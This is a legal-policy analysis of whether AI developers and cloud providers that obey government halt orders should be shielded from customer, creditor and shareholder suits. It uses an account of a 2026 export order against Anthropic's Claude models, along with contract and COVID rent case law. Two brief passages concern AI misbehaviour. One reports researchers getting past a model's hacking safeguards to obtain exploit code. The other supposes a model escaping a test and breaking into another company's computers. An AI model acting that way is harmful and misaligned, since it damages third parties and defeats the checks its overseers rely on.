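# Liability protection for AI developers and cloud providers that obey a government halt order

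## What a halt order stops and who could sue over it

A halt order is a binding government order to suspend or restrict the training, internal use or supply of an AI model. When an order arrives, the developer will usually have promised customers access to the model, and the cloud provider will usually have promised the developer computing power. Both will have raised money based on those promises. Obeying the order means breaking some of them, and people who lose money as a result may sue.

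A legislature that creates a power to halt AI models has to decide whether to protect the firms that obey. A partial precedent is the US Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 (the PREP Act), which protects those who make, distribute or give vaccines and other medical countermeasures in a declared emergency. The problem has already arisen in practice. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shut off its two newest models for everyone after the US Commerce Department barred it from giving any foreign national access.

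### What each firm would have to stop

A halt order could stop a developer's work at several stages. One is training, the long computation on thousands of chips that produces a model. If training stops, the developer keeps paying rent on idle chips, and a partner who was promised the finished model by a certain date will not get it on time. An order could also stop internal use, in which the developer's own staff run a model, often one not yet on sale, to write code or do research. Few outsiders have a contract that depends on internal use, though a partner in a joint research project might.

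Withdrawing a model from sale has the widest effect. Customers use the model over the internet, and the developer's chips run it for each request, a step called inference. Once inference stops, every product that depends on the model stops responding at the same moment. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that is not yet law, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a firm to stop inference, cut off users or shut a model down after a serious incident. The bill does not mention training.

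A cloud provider owns or leases the data centers where developers train and run their models. The government might order it to suspend the chips assigned to a training run or to cut off the developer's access altogether, perhaps because officials doubt that the developer can or will comply by itself. Large cloud companies also sell other firms' models on their own platforms, and would have to withdraw a halted model there too. A provider that cannot tell the forbidden job from the developer's other work may suspend everything to be safe. Stopping more than an order requires, whether for caution, convenience or advantage, is called over-compliance. It matters in court because a firm can blame the government only for what the government ordered.

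### An example with invented figures

Suppose the government orders a developer to withdraw its main model and to stop training the next one, both for 90 days. Four sums are at stake:

- Business customers have prepaid $200 million for use of the model during those 90 days.
- The developer owes its cloud provider $300 million for the quarter under a take-or-pay contract, in which the buyer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it.
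- A hospital schedules its operations with software that a small vendor built on the model. The software fails, and the hospital loses $5 million.
- The developer's market value falls by $20 billion.

The fall in market value is about forty times the other sums combined. It is also the hardest to recover, since shareholders cannot sue merely because a share price fell.

### Who could sue, and for what

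Business customers would allege breach of contract. They would want their $200 million back, and some would also claim the cost of switching to another model and the profits they lost in the meantime. How much a customer can claim depends on what the developer promised. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported from Anthropic's prospectus that roughly 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by use. Much of its revenue comes without a long-term commitment, and customers can often leave with little or no notice, so those customers have little money tied up. But Anthropic has been moving businesses into multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend, and the more of these it signs, the more commitments a halt would break.

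Developers can use their contracts to limit their liability for a halt. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company may suspend service that the law prohibits, and it accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses. A customer who had prepaid could argue that a refund for undelivered service is not compensation for a loss. The developer might also argue that the customer should have had a second model ready, a precaution that TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggested for businesses worried about a sudden shutdown.

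Firms that resell a model, or build their own products on it, can end up both suing and being sued. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reports that Figma, which makes design software, had built AI features for federal agencies on Claude, and warned investors in May 2026 that a government bar on Anthropic could harm its sales to them. In the example, the hospital would sue the software vendor, with which it has a contract, and the vendor would sue the developer for whatever it had to pay. The hospital might also sue the developer directly for negligence, arguing that the developer gave no warning or kept no fallback running. That claim would be weaker, because American courts seldom award damages for purely financial losses to someone outside the contract. But the developer's contract terms may not block it, because the hospital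 never agreed to them.

The developer and the cloud provider would fight over the $300 million, and much depends on who received the order. If the government told only the developer to stop, the provider's machines are still available, and the provider will demand full payment. If the government told the provider to switch the machines off, the developer will argue that it received nothing for its money, and may claim damages for the lost training time. Standard terms may give the developer little protection. The customer agreement of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, excuses either side's failure to perform because of a government order, but the clause opens with the words "Except for payment obligations". Contracts worth billions have negotiated terms, which may well differ. Kahn put Anthropic's commitments to buy cloud computing at $475 billion or more, much of it payable however little the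 company uses.

A cloud provider's own creditors could also sue it. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, pays for its infrastructure mainly by borrowing against its customers' take-or-pay contracts, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. It leases or licenses its data center space, often for years at a fixed capacity, and Microsoft alone supplied about 67% of its revenue in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave had $14 billion of debt and $34 billion of scheduled lease payments that November. If a big customer stopped paying for a quarter, such a provider might miss its own payments. Its lender would then allege default and perhaps demand the whole loan early, and its landlord would sue for rent. The halt would matter little to either, since the order forbids computing but not payment. A statute that protects only actions taken to obey the order would probably not cover these debts.

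To sue, shareholders must allege more than a fall in the share price. Most likely, they would allege that the company hid or played down the risk of a halt, so they paid too much for their shares. They could also sue the directors in the company's name, alleging that careless management provoked the order. Anthropic now has public shareholders, having priced its share offering on November 18, 2026, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). The company warned in its prospectus that government action could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported. That warning would help the company answer a general charge of concealment, but it would help less if the directors already knew of a particular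 incident that was likely to bring an order.

### Compliance shield and harm immunity

The claims so far all arise from stopping a service. A compliance shield is a statutory rule that a firm cannot be held liable for what it did, or failed to do, because it obeyed a government order. Harm immunity protects a firm from suits over damage caused by a product, not by stopping its supply. If the hospital's software stops working because of the order, a compliance shield could block the $5 million claim. But suppose a doctor followed the software's advice on a dose a week before the order, and the advice was wrong and harmed the patient. The shield would not block the patient's claim, because the harm did not result from obeying the order.

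The patient's case would be difficult to prove in its own way. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, explained that when a business has adapted a vendor's model, a court has to work out whether an injury came from the model, the data or the way the business governed its use. Bhargava added that some states will not let a firm blame the AI itself. The immediate cause is easier to identify in a suit over a shutdown, because it is documented and dated.

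The two kinds of claim overlap when the developer's own conduct led to the order. Suppose its model got out of a test and broke into another company's computers, and the government halted it for that reason. The company whose computers were damaged has a claim over harm. The developer's customers have a claim over stopping, but they will also argue that decent precautions would have prevented the order. The customers lose if the shield depends only on whether the developer obeyed. If the statute makes an exception for firms that brought the order on themselves, the customers' claim can proceed, but the court then faces a long inquiry into fault, which is much of what the shield was meant to avoid.

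An advocate of protection would argue that a halt may matter most in its first hours, and that a firm expecting many lawsuits has a reason to spend those hours disputing what the order covers. The advocate would add that it is unfair to punish a firm for obeying when it had no choice, because under the AI Kill Switch Act, defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and a petition for reconsideration would not pause the order. An opponent would answer that a shield does not eliminate the loss. The hospital is still $5 million short, though it had no more choice than the developer and could do far less to prevent the incident. If the developer was careless, the shield also spares it part of the cost of its carelessness, which creates what economists call moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. How much this matters depends on how much of the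 developer's loss the shield removes. In the example, the developer's owners are $20 billion poorer, and a shield against claims of a few hundred million dollars would give back only a small fraction of that.

### Five legal tools

A legislature can protect firms that obey a halt order by giving them a defense or an immunity. It can also leave them open to suit and address the cost of those suits in some other way.

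A *defense* is a reason that the defendant is not liable, and the defendant must prove it. When the customers sue for their $200 million, the developer produces the order and shows that it covered the model they had paid for. If the developer also withdrew two other models out of caution, the defense fails for those two. Even if the developer wins, it could spend years in litigation and have to hand over internal documents.

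An *immunity* bars the suit itself. A judge can dismiss the hospital's claim near the start, without examining whether the developer could have given a day's notice or kept an older model running for hospitals. The hospital then bears the $5 million loss.

An *indemnity* is a promise by one party, here the government, to reimburse another for what it has to pay. If the hospital sues and wins, the developer pays $5 million and the government refunds it with taxpayers' money. A developer that expects a refund has less reason to contest the claim or bargain over the amount, so governments that give indemnities may want to control the defense. The terms would also have to specify whether the indemnity covers the $300 million, which is a bill the developer agreed to in advance, not damages for a wrong. Private firms often indemnify each other, but for other risks. Anthropic, for instance, indemnifies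 its paying customers against certain intellectual-property claims but offers them no similar protection for a suspension.

A *compensation fund* uses public or industry money to pay those who suffered losses from an event, and claimants do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The hospital submits its accounts, and the fund pays all or part of its $5 million loss. Somebody has to decide who qualifies. Paying the hospital and the prepaid customers in full would cost $205 million, and including the shareholders would raise the total to more than $20 billion.

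A *cap on damages* limits how much a defendant must pay without changing whether it is liable. Anthropic's terms, for example, limit most damages to the fees a customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. Under such a cap, the customers in the example could recover their $200 million if they had paid it within that period, but nothing for the business they lost. A hospital that had paid $400,000 in fees could recover at most that amount of its $5 million loss. A cap in a contract generally binds only the parties to it, but a cap in a statute could also bind a hospital that bought its software from someone else.

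A statute can combine these tools. If it gives the developer immunity and lets the hospital apply to a fund, whoever finances the fund bears the $5 million, and no court has to decide whether the developer was careless.

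## What happened when technology firms were told to cut off service

Three recent cases show how technology firms responded when a government told them to cut off customers, and who went to court afterwards. The closest to a halt order is the US Commerce Department's restriction of two Anthropic models in June 2026. In the other two, both from 2025, Microsoft suspended service to an Indian oil refiner after European sanctions, and the US Justice Department promised Apple, Google and others that they could keep serving TikTok despite a statutory ban.

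### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the researchers' report.

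The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a particular firm that it needs an export license. Anthropic now needed a license to give any foreign national anywhere access to either model, including its own foreign staff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the requirement would last "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited a risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.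 Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's review of that summer's events. It had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models kept running. Anthropic apologized to customers and said a narrow weakness in the safeguards did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

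On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), allowing Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On June 30 he told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. According to Spencer Fane, the department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances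 changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but set no criteria for doing so.

Nothing in the public record suggests that fear of lawsuits, which a compliance shield is meant to remove, delayed Anthropic's compliance. The company disputed the reasons for the order but obeyed it the same evening. The threat of criminal penalties probably mattered more to it than the risk of customer claims, and its terms of service already let it suspend what the law prohibits. Obeying was also fairly cheap, since the models had been on sale for three days. A developer that owes $300 million for idle chips might be slower to comply.

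### What customers and resellers got

According to Spencer Fane, the department imposed and lifted the controls without notifying or consulting the businesses that depended on the models. Cloud companies that resell Claude were in a similar position. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, Anthropic restored it first on its own platforms and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible".

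A liability shield limited to the firm that received the order would not cover resellers. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, not to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which resold its model. If a customer sued one of them over losing access to the model, the reseller could say only that its supplier had obeyed an order, and would have to rely on its contract terms for protection.

The refunds were small. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026) described prorated refunds for subscribers who upgraded between June 9 and June 14, if they canceled by June 20. The evidence for this offer is thin, consisting of user reports and press coverage, and Anthropic's standard support pages describe payments as generally non-refundable (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026).

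Subscribers had also lost part of a launch offer. Anthropic had included Fable 5 in its paid plans at no extra cost through June 22, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, and the shutdown took away about ten of the offer's fourteen days. When the model returned, Anthropic included it for seven days and let subscribers spend only half of their weekly allowance on it. After complaints, the company extended the offer twice, finally to July 19, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic extends Claude Fable 5 access to July 19 amid user backlash* (2026). Subscribers on some plans then received free credits, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* (2026) describes these as a way to ease the move to pay-as-you-go pricing, not as compensation for the days lost in June.

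One customer sued the government, in a case to which Anthropic was not a party. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, filed its complaint in Washington on June 23. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order applied to them. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the order aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week after the filing.

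A compliance shield for Anthropic would not have affected Legion's suit against the US government, because the shield protects only firms. But Legion alleged a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It needed that allegation to show that the order had injured it, and a customer suing Anthropic for breach of contract would begin with the same allegation.

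Anthropic has since told investors in its prospectus that an order like June's could come again, Business Standard reported. It also warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" in response to its views on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Because of its separate dispute with the Pentagon, it said, customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The June order gives customers the same reason to seek such protections. Spencer Fane's lawyers advised businesses to ask AI vendors for lower fees during a government-ordered outage, help moving to another model and prompt notice of any pending order. Customers who secure these terms will have stronger claims in the next halt than they had in June.

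### The users whom the order did not cover

The shutdown for all users went further than the letter required. The letter used a regulatory definition of foreign nationals that excludes citizens and lawful residents of the United States, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. It also covered sending the models out of the country, so an American using Fable 5 in Paris might have been covered. Americans using it within the United States were not covered, but they lost access too.

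Suppose an Ohio accounting firm whose staff were all US citizens sued Anthropic over the 18-day cutoff. If the statute protected only what an order required, it would not protect Anthropic, which could have kept serving the firm without breaking any rule. If the statute protected whatever was reasonably necessary to comply, Anthropic would have a good defense for the first night, because it had 90 minutes to comply and could not tell the firm apart from other customers.

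That answer weakens as the days pass. The accountants could say that by the second week Anthropic might have asked its business customers to certify who worked for them, and that sorting customers by organization was evidently possible, since on June 26 the government cleared a set of named US organizations for Mythos 5. Anthropic could reply that this took the government's approval, that a customer's certificate may be wrong, and that Anthropic, not the customer, would face the penalties for a mistake. Legion illustrates the difficulty, since it is an American company in San Jose, but its address doesn't show where its developers work. A court would have to decide, perhaps after a trial, when the blanket shutdown stopped being reasonable. A legislature could avoid some of this by protecting a broad shutdown for the first few days and a narrower one after that.

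Under a generous rule, a firm could use a halt to escape promises it no longer wants to keep. A developer short of computing power, for example, might welcome an excuse to drop its lowest-paying subscribers. Anthropic does not appear to have done this. It withdrew its newest product three days after launch and left the rest on sale, losing revenue and goodwill shortly before a share offering. A firm that loses this much by doing more than an order requires has its own reason to restore service quickly. That incentive would be weaker if the withdrawn model were losing money.

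There was also some doubt about whether the order was lawful. For years the department had treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export, and Mayer Brown's lawyers pointed out that three of its advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, were still on its website. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model itself. According to the essay in Harvard Law Review, the government would probably reply that a rival can collect enough answers to train a copy (a technique called distillation), but this argument is a stretch under the existing rules. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for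 export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026).

The doubt about the order's legality matters for a liability shield because many statutes protect people only when they follow a *lawful* order. Anthropic had to decide on a Friday evening, and under such a statute its protection would have depended on a question that export lawyers were still arguing about weeks later. Protecting firms that obey any order that appears valid would solve this problem, but customers would then bear the losses from an order the government had no power to give, unless the government compensated them.

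An exception for firms that bring an order on themselves would have been just as hard to apply, because both sides in a customer's lawsuit could have quoted the government. A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic tested the Amazon findings and reported that several older or rival models could find the same flaws. It also said that the Commerce Department's AI testing center had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

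### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy, which is about 49% owned by the Russian state oil company Rosneft, runs one of India's largest oil refineries. The European Union put Nayara on its sanctions list on July 18, 2025, and a few days later Microsoft cut off the company's email and Teams accounts. Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, saying it could not reach its own data or use software it had already paid for. It argued that the sanctions were European and that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to cut off service. Microsoft restored the service by July 30, before the court had ruled, and the case ended.

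Nayara sued its supplier, Microsoft, within days. Like Legion, it mainly wanted its service back. If Anthropic's and Microsoft's shutdowns went too far, they did so for different reasons. Anthropic did not know which of its users were foreign. Microsoft knew who Nayara was, but it was unclear what the law required. EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU and business done there, and it is not obvious how far that reaches when an American company serves an Indian one. The quick return of service suggests that Microsoft had options other than a full suspension. It does not prove that the first decision was wrong, since Microsoft said it was discussing continued service with the EU, and a cautious lawyer might well have advised suspending service before consulting anyone.

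The case also shows a limit of any national liability shield. An American statute can require American courts to dismiss a claim, but a court in Delhi would apply its own rules and might give little weight to a foreign government's order or the immunity attached to it. The contract may send disputes to an American court, though consumer law in some countries overrides such clauses. The June order cut off foreigners in particular, who are the customers most likely to be able to sue outside the United States.

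### The TikTok letters

In 2024 Congress passed a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States after January 19, 2025, unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control. The penalty is up to $5,000 for each user, which for 170 million American users could in theory reach $850 billion. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. On January 20 President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he later extended the pause several times.

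Even after that order, Apple and Google did not restore the app until mid-February, once Attorney General Pam Bondi had written to them. The Justice Department sent similar letters to Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and other suppliers. It told the companies that they could serve TikTok without breaking the law or incurring liability, and in some letters it permanently waived any claims the government might have had against them.

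The firms in this case wanted protection for continuing a service, while a compliance shield protects firms for stopping one. Still, the letters are the best recent test of whether an executive promise can substitute for a statute. They persuaded some of the world's most cautious legal departments. The companies would also have a decent defense if a later government sued them, because American courts are reluctant to punish people for doing what responsible officials told them was legal. But a president cannot repeal an act of Congress, and a future attorney general could argue that Bondi had no power to waive the penalties. The usual time limit for federal civil penalties is five years, so the companies could still face them after the administration that made the promise has left office.

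A letter like this would give far less protection to a firm that obeys a halt order. The Justice Department, which enforces the TikTok law, was waiving the government's own claims in its letters. After a halt, the claims would belong to customers, landlords and hospitals, and the department cannot waive those. It could offer to indemnify the firm, but it could pay only with money that Congress has approved. An executive promise may therefore reassure a firm about penalties, but protection from private suits has to come from legislation or from existing contracts and legal doctrines.

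The letters did not settle matters with shareholders either. Tony Tan, a software engineer who owns shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, sued the Justice Department under the Freedom of Information Act to get the letters, which it released in July 2025. He also sued Alphabet in Delaware for internal records about its decision to carry TikTok despite the ban. Such a suit seeks documents, not damages, but shareholders often use one to prepare a case against the directors. Directors who obey a halt order are in a safer position than Alphabet's because they can point to a law they followed. Shareholders could still ask for records of what the company did before the order.

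### How much the shortage of lawsuits proves

Legion's suit is the only one known to have been filed over the June shutdown, and it was not against Anthropic. An opponent of a liability shield could fairly say that the shutdown did not lead to many lawsuits. But for several reasons, this halt would have produced few suits even if a longer one would produce many.

The shutdown lasted 18 days, and customers had used the models for only three days before it began. Hardly anyone could have built something like a hospital scheduling system on Fable 5 by then, and those who had started could fall back on an older Claude model that still worked. A subscriber who paid for Anthropic's $200-a-month plan only to use Fable 5 lost about $120 in fees. Few people would sue alone over that amount, though a lawyer might sue on behalf of a whole class of subscribers. One Claude subscriber has already proposed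 a class action over a different grievance, that the expensive plans allow less use than advertised, according to a report carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

Larger customers had other reasons not to sue for damages. They wanted the model restored and expected to keep buying from Anthropic. If they asked for money, they may have settled for a discount or gone to private arbitration, which leaves no public court record. Nayara and Legion both went to court while the service was still off, and they asked for access. Damages become worth suing for when access returns too late to save a contract or a business, and neither outage lasted that long.

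None of the three cases involved a training run, a developer that stopped paying for reserved chips, or a lender that called in a cloud provider's debt. They therefore offer no evidence about the $300 million cloud bill, the largest contract claim in the 90-day example. It is also too early to know how many suits the June 2026 case will lead to. California, for instance, generally allows four years to sue for breach of a written contract, so a customer with a claim under its law would have until the summer of 2030.

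## What contract and securities law already excuse

Liability under American contract law is strict by default. A firm that breaks a promise owes damages even if it took every care, unless general contract law or the contract itself excuses it. A developer that obeys a halt order will usually have a good excuse against customers who want damages for lost access. Its excuse will be much weaker against a cloud provider that wants to be paid, and it will have none against shareholders, whose complaints concern what the company said and did before the order.

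### When an order excuses a broken promise

The general rule appears in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American case law by the judges, professors and practicing lawyers of the American Law Institute. The Restatement is not binding, but courts often follow it. Section 261 excuses a party from performing if a later event makes performance impracticable, both sides had assumed at signing that the event would not happen, the party did not cause it through its own fault, and neither the contract nor the circumstances put the risk on that party.

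A government order meets the second condition under Section 264. McIntyre (2020), a lawyer at Reed Smith, explains that the section treats the absence of such an order, domestic or foreign, as something the parties took for granted. A halted developer would not have to prove what anybody was thinking when the contract was signed, but would still have to meet the other three conditions.

McIntyre's example is *Organizacion JD v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government seized more than $12 million in wire transfers that it believed were drug money, and the plaintiffs sued two banks for failing to complete them. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that the seizure had made performance impossible. A cloud provider told to switch off a developer's chips would be in much the same position as those banks.

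Courts are far less likely to excuse a party when the government has made a contract unprofitable without forbidding performance. *An Economic Perspective on Contractual Excuse* (Johnston, 2025) found 195 New York decisions that cited the state's leading case on impossibility. Only one granted an excuse, and in that case performing would have violated a court order. Johnston, who favors narrow excuses on economic grounds because they let firms rely on each other's promises, reports that courts nationwide since 1900 have hardly ever excused anyone under the default rules unless a government order prohibited performance. For a developer, that exception matters most because serving a halted model would be illegal.

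A developer excused from paying damages may still have to refund its customers. In the running example, the business customers who had prepaid $200 million could not claim lost profits or the cost of switching, but they could ordinarily recover what they had paid for service they had not received, unless the contract says otherwise. In a New York case that Johnston describes, pandemic restrictions let a wedding party cancel its booking, but the venue kept a $3,875 fee because the contract made it non-refundable.

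The excuse may weaken as halts become familiar. New York courts refuse to excuse a party that could have foreseen the event and provided for it in the contract. Anthropic has warned investors that an order like June's could recur, and TechTarget reported that some companies already ask AI vendors for contract terms that let them shut a system down. A customer who signs in 2027 could argue that the developer accepted the risk of a halt by promising uninterrupted access without mentioning halts. Section 264 only partly answers this argument, because a court could still find that the parties assigned the risk themselves.

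### Orders that later prove invalid

Almost every state has adopted section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods. New York's version, published by the State Senate as *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions*, protects a seller who complies in good faith with a domestic or foreign government order, "whether or not it later proves to be invalid." This rule would have suited the June order, because lawyers were still debating its legality weeks later.

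In return, the seller must notify buyers promptly. If the order removes only part of its capacity, the seller must divide the rest among its customers in a fair and reasonable way. It may also set aside a share for regular customers who have no current contract and for its own manufacturing needs. Under this rule, a developer left with half its usual computing power could probably keep some for its own work, but it would have trouble defending a decision to run its research at full speed while cutting off customers who had paid.

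It is doubtful that any of this applies to AI models, because the rules cover goods, which are movable things. Courts have often treated software on a disk as goods, but the user of a hosted model never receives a copy of it. The textbook chapter *Excuses for Nonperformance* points to similar rules for leases of goods, in section 2A-405 of the Code, and for international sales, in Article 79 of the United Nations sales convention. The lease rule probably does not fit chips rented in a cloud data center, because a lease normally gives the customer possession and the cloud provider keeps possession of the chips.

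A judge could still apply the Code's rule by analogy, and the official commentary on section 264 is similar. It also does not require the order to be valid, but the party must have tried in good faith, where appropriate, to avoid having it apply. It is unclear how hard a developer would have to try. Since a petition would not pause an order under the AI Kill Switch Act, a customer would have little basis for objecting that a developer complied before petitioning. The customer might have a stronger objection if the developer never petitioned.

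### What the contracts provide

Most commercial contracts contain a force majeure clause, which excuses performance when a listed outside event, often a government act, prevents it. Johnston distinguishes whether the clause covers the event from whether it excuses the particular obligation that the party failed to meet, two questions that judges and drafters often treat as one. A firm that owes money often shows that the clause covers the event but not that it excuses payment. After the COVID-19 closures, courts consistently held that clauses listing government orders or regulations covered the closures, but many of those clauses excluded rent from the obligations they excused.

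Judges, especially in New York, read the list of events in a force majeure clause narrowly. In *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), the leading New York case, a roller-rink tenant could not renew its liability insurance because insurers had stopped writing such policies. The lease excused delays from strikes, shortages, government restrictions and "other similar causes." The state's highest court held that losing insurance was not a similar cause, because the listed events interrupt a business's daily operations.

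AI developers' standard terms protect them well. The version of Anthropic's terms recorded by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, disclaims liability for suspensions that the law requires and also for suspensions caused by a vendor cutting off something Anthropic needs. The disclaimer would therefore also apply if the government sent its order to the cloud provider and not to Anthropic. OpenAI's business terms excuse failures, other than failures to pay, caused by events beyond a party's reasonable control, and limit most damages to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

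Cloud providers' terms are similar, but some differences could matter in a halt. Google Cloud's force majeure clause gives natural disasters, terrorism, riots and war as examples and does not mention government orders. A separate clause lets Google suspend service immediately if it reasonably believes the law requires it, which would protect Google even if it reasonably misread an order. AWS's force majeure clause covers government orders but does not excuse payments. AWS also promises service credits, which are discounts of up to 100% of the monthly charge, when its computing service goes down. The credits don't apply to outages from causes outside AWS's reasonable control, so a developer would probably get none for a halt.

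Large customers negotiate their own terms, and the June order gave them reasons to ask for stronger ones. Spencer Fane's lawyers recommend clauses that name export controls and other government restrictions, and remedies that increase if the government makes a safety finding against the vendor or the vendor admits to losing control of a model. A developer that agreed to such remedies would give up much of the excuse available under general law.

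### How courts treated the COVID-19 closure orders

In the spring of 2020, state governors closed much of the American economy by executive order. The lawsuits that followed, mostly over rent, produced the largest recent body of rulings on contracts interrupted by a government. A tenant who could not open a shop but could still pay rent resembles a developer that is barred from training its model but still owes its cloud provider $300 million.

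The auction house Phillips won outright against the art dealer JN. Phillips had promised JN at least $5 million for a painting by Rudolf Stingel, to be sold in New York in May 2020. It postponed the auction on March 14, two days before the governor banned gatherings of 50 or more, and canceled the agreement on June 1. It held the auction online a month later without JN's painting. The contract excused Phillips if it had to postpone for "circumstances beyond our or your reasonable control," followed by a list of disasters that did not include government orders.

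In *JN Contemporary Art LLC v. Phillips Auctioneers LLC* (2022), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of JN's suit. It reasoned that the pandemic and the closure orders were large disruptions outside anyone's control, like the events listed in the contract's force majeure clause. Phillips had no duty to offer an online sale instead of the promised live one, and its motives for canceling were irrelevant. It also didn't matter that Phillips acted two days before the closure orders, since the auction would soon have been illegal anyway.

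All of this favors halted firms, but relying on it heavily would be risky. Johnston argues that the court got New York law wrong, because the clause didn't list government orders and *Kel Kim* requires judges to read such lists narrowly. Another court could agree with Johnston when interpreting a clause like Google Cloud's.

Tenants occasionally won partial relief from rent. In *In re Hitz Restaurant Group*, decided in June 2020, a Chicago restaurant stopped paying rent after Illinois banned dine-in service. Its lease excused both parties from obligations that government orders "hindered". The lease said that lack of money was no excuse, but it made no exception for rent. Mayer Brown's *An Act of God, or Another Failing Restaurant?* (2020) recounts that the bankruptcy judge held that the order had caused the nonpayment. But the restaurant could still sell takeout, which the judge estimated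 preserved 25% of the premises' usefulness, so the judge ordered it to pay 25% of the rent for April through June. The restaurant had already been behind on its rent in late 2019, before the pandemic, but its landlord never argued that the order was therefore not the real cause of the nonpayment.

A Boston judge ruled in 2021 that Caffè Nero, a coffee chain, owed no rent for March 24 to June 22, 2020, when Massachusetts barred indoor service. *Declaration of Joseph Boyd in Opposition to Plaintiff's Application* (Boyd, 2021) reproduced the ruling for use in a similar dispute in California. The chain's 15-year lease allowed it to use the premises only as a sit-down Caffè Nero café. The lease also had a force majeure clause that excluded payments, but the judge decided that the clause dealt only with events that make performance impossible. Caffè Nero could have paid the rent but would have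 received nothing for it, which is a separate excuse called frustration of purpose.

A Massachusetts appeals court later declined to follow that reasoning. In *Inland Commercial Real Estate Services, LLC v. ASA EWC, LLC*, Shin (2023) wrote that the Caffè Nero decision was not binding and that the vast majority of courts had refused to find frustration in a temporary closure. The tenant, a waxing salon, had to close for three months of a ten-year lease, but it stayed in possession, could still sell some goods and reopened when the order ended. The court upheld a judgment of $86,841.64, which included rent for the closed months. Shin added that even a successful claim of temporary frustration would ordinarily only have postponed the rent.

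The clothing retailer Gap lost on similar grounds in New York. It closed all its American stores three days before the governor's order and then stopped paying rent, including on two Manhattan stores that it later used for curbside pickup and filling online orders. A federal judge held in *Gap v. Ponte Gadea* (2021) that performance had remained possible and the leases still had some value. Gap also could not call government controls in a public emergency unforeseeable, because its force majeure clause mentioned them. But the lease reduced the rent only for physical damage such as a fire.

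These rulings leave out the many landlords and tenants who settled by renegotiating. But they show fairly clearly that when a dispute reaches a judge, an order excuses the act it forbids and seldom excuses payment.

### When the firm brought the order on itself

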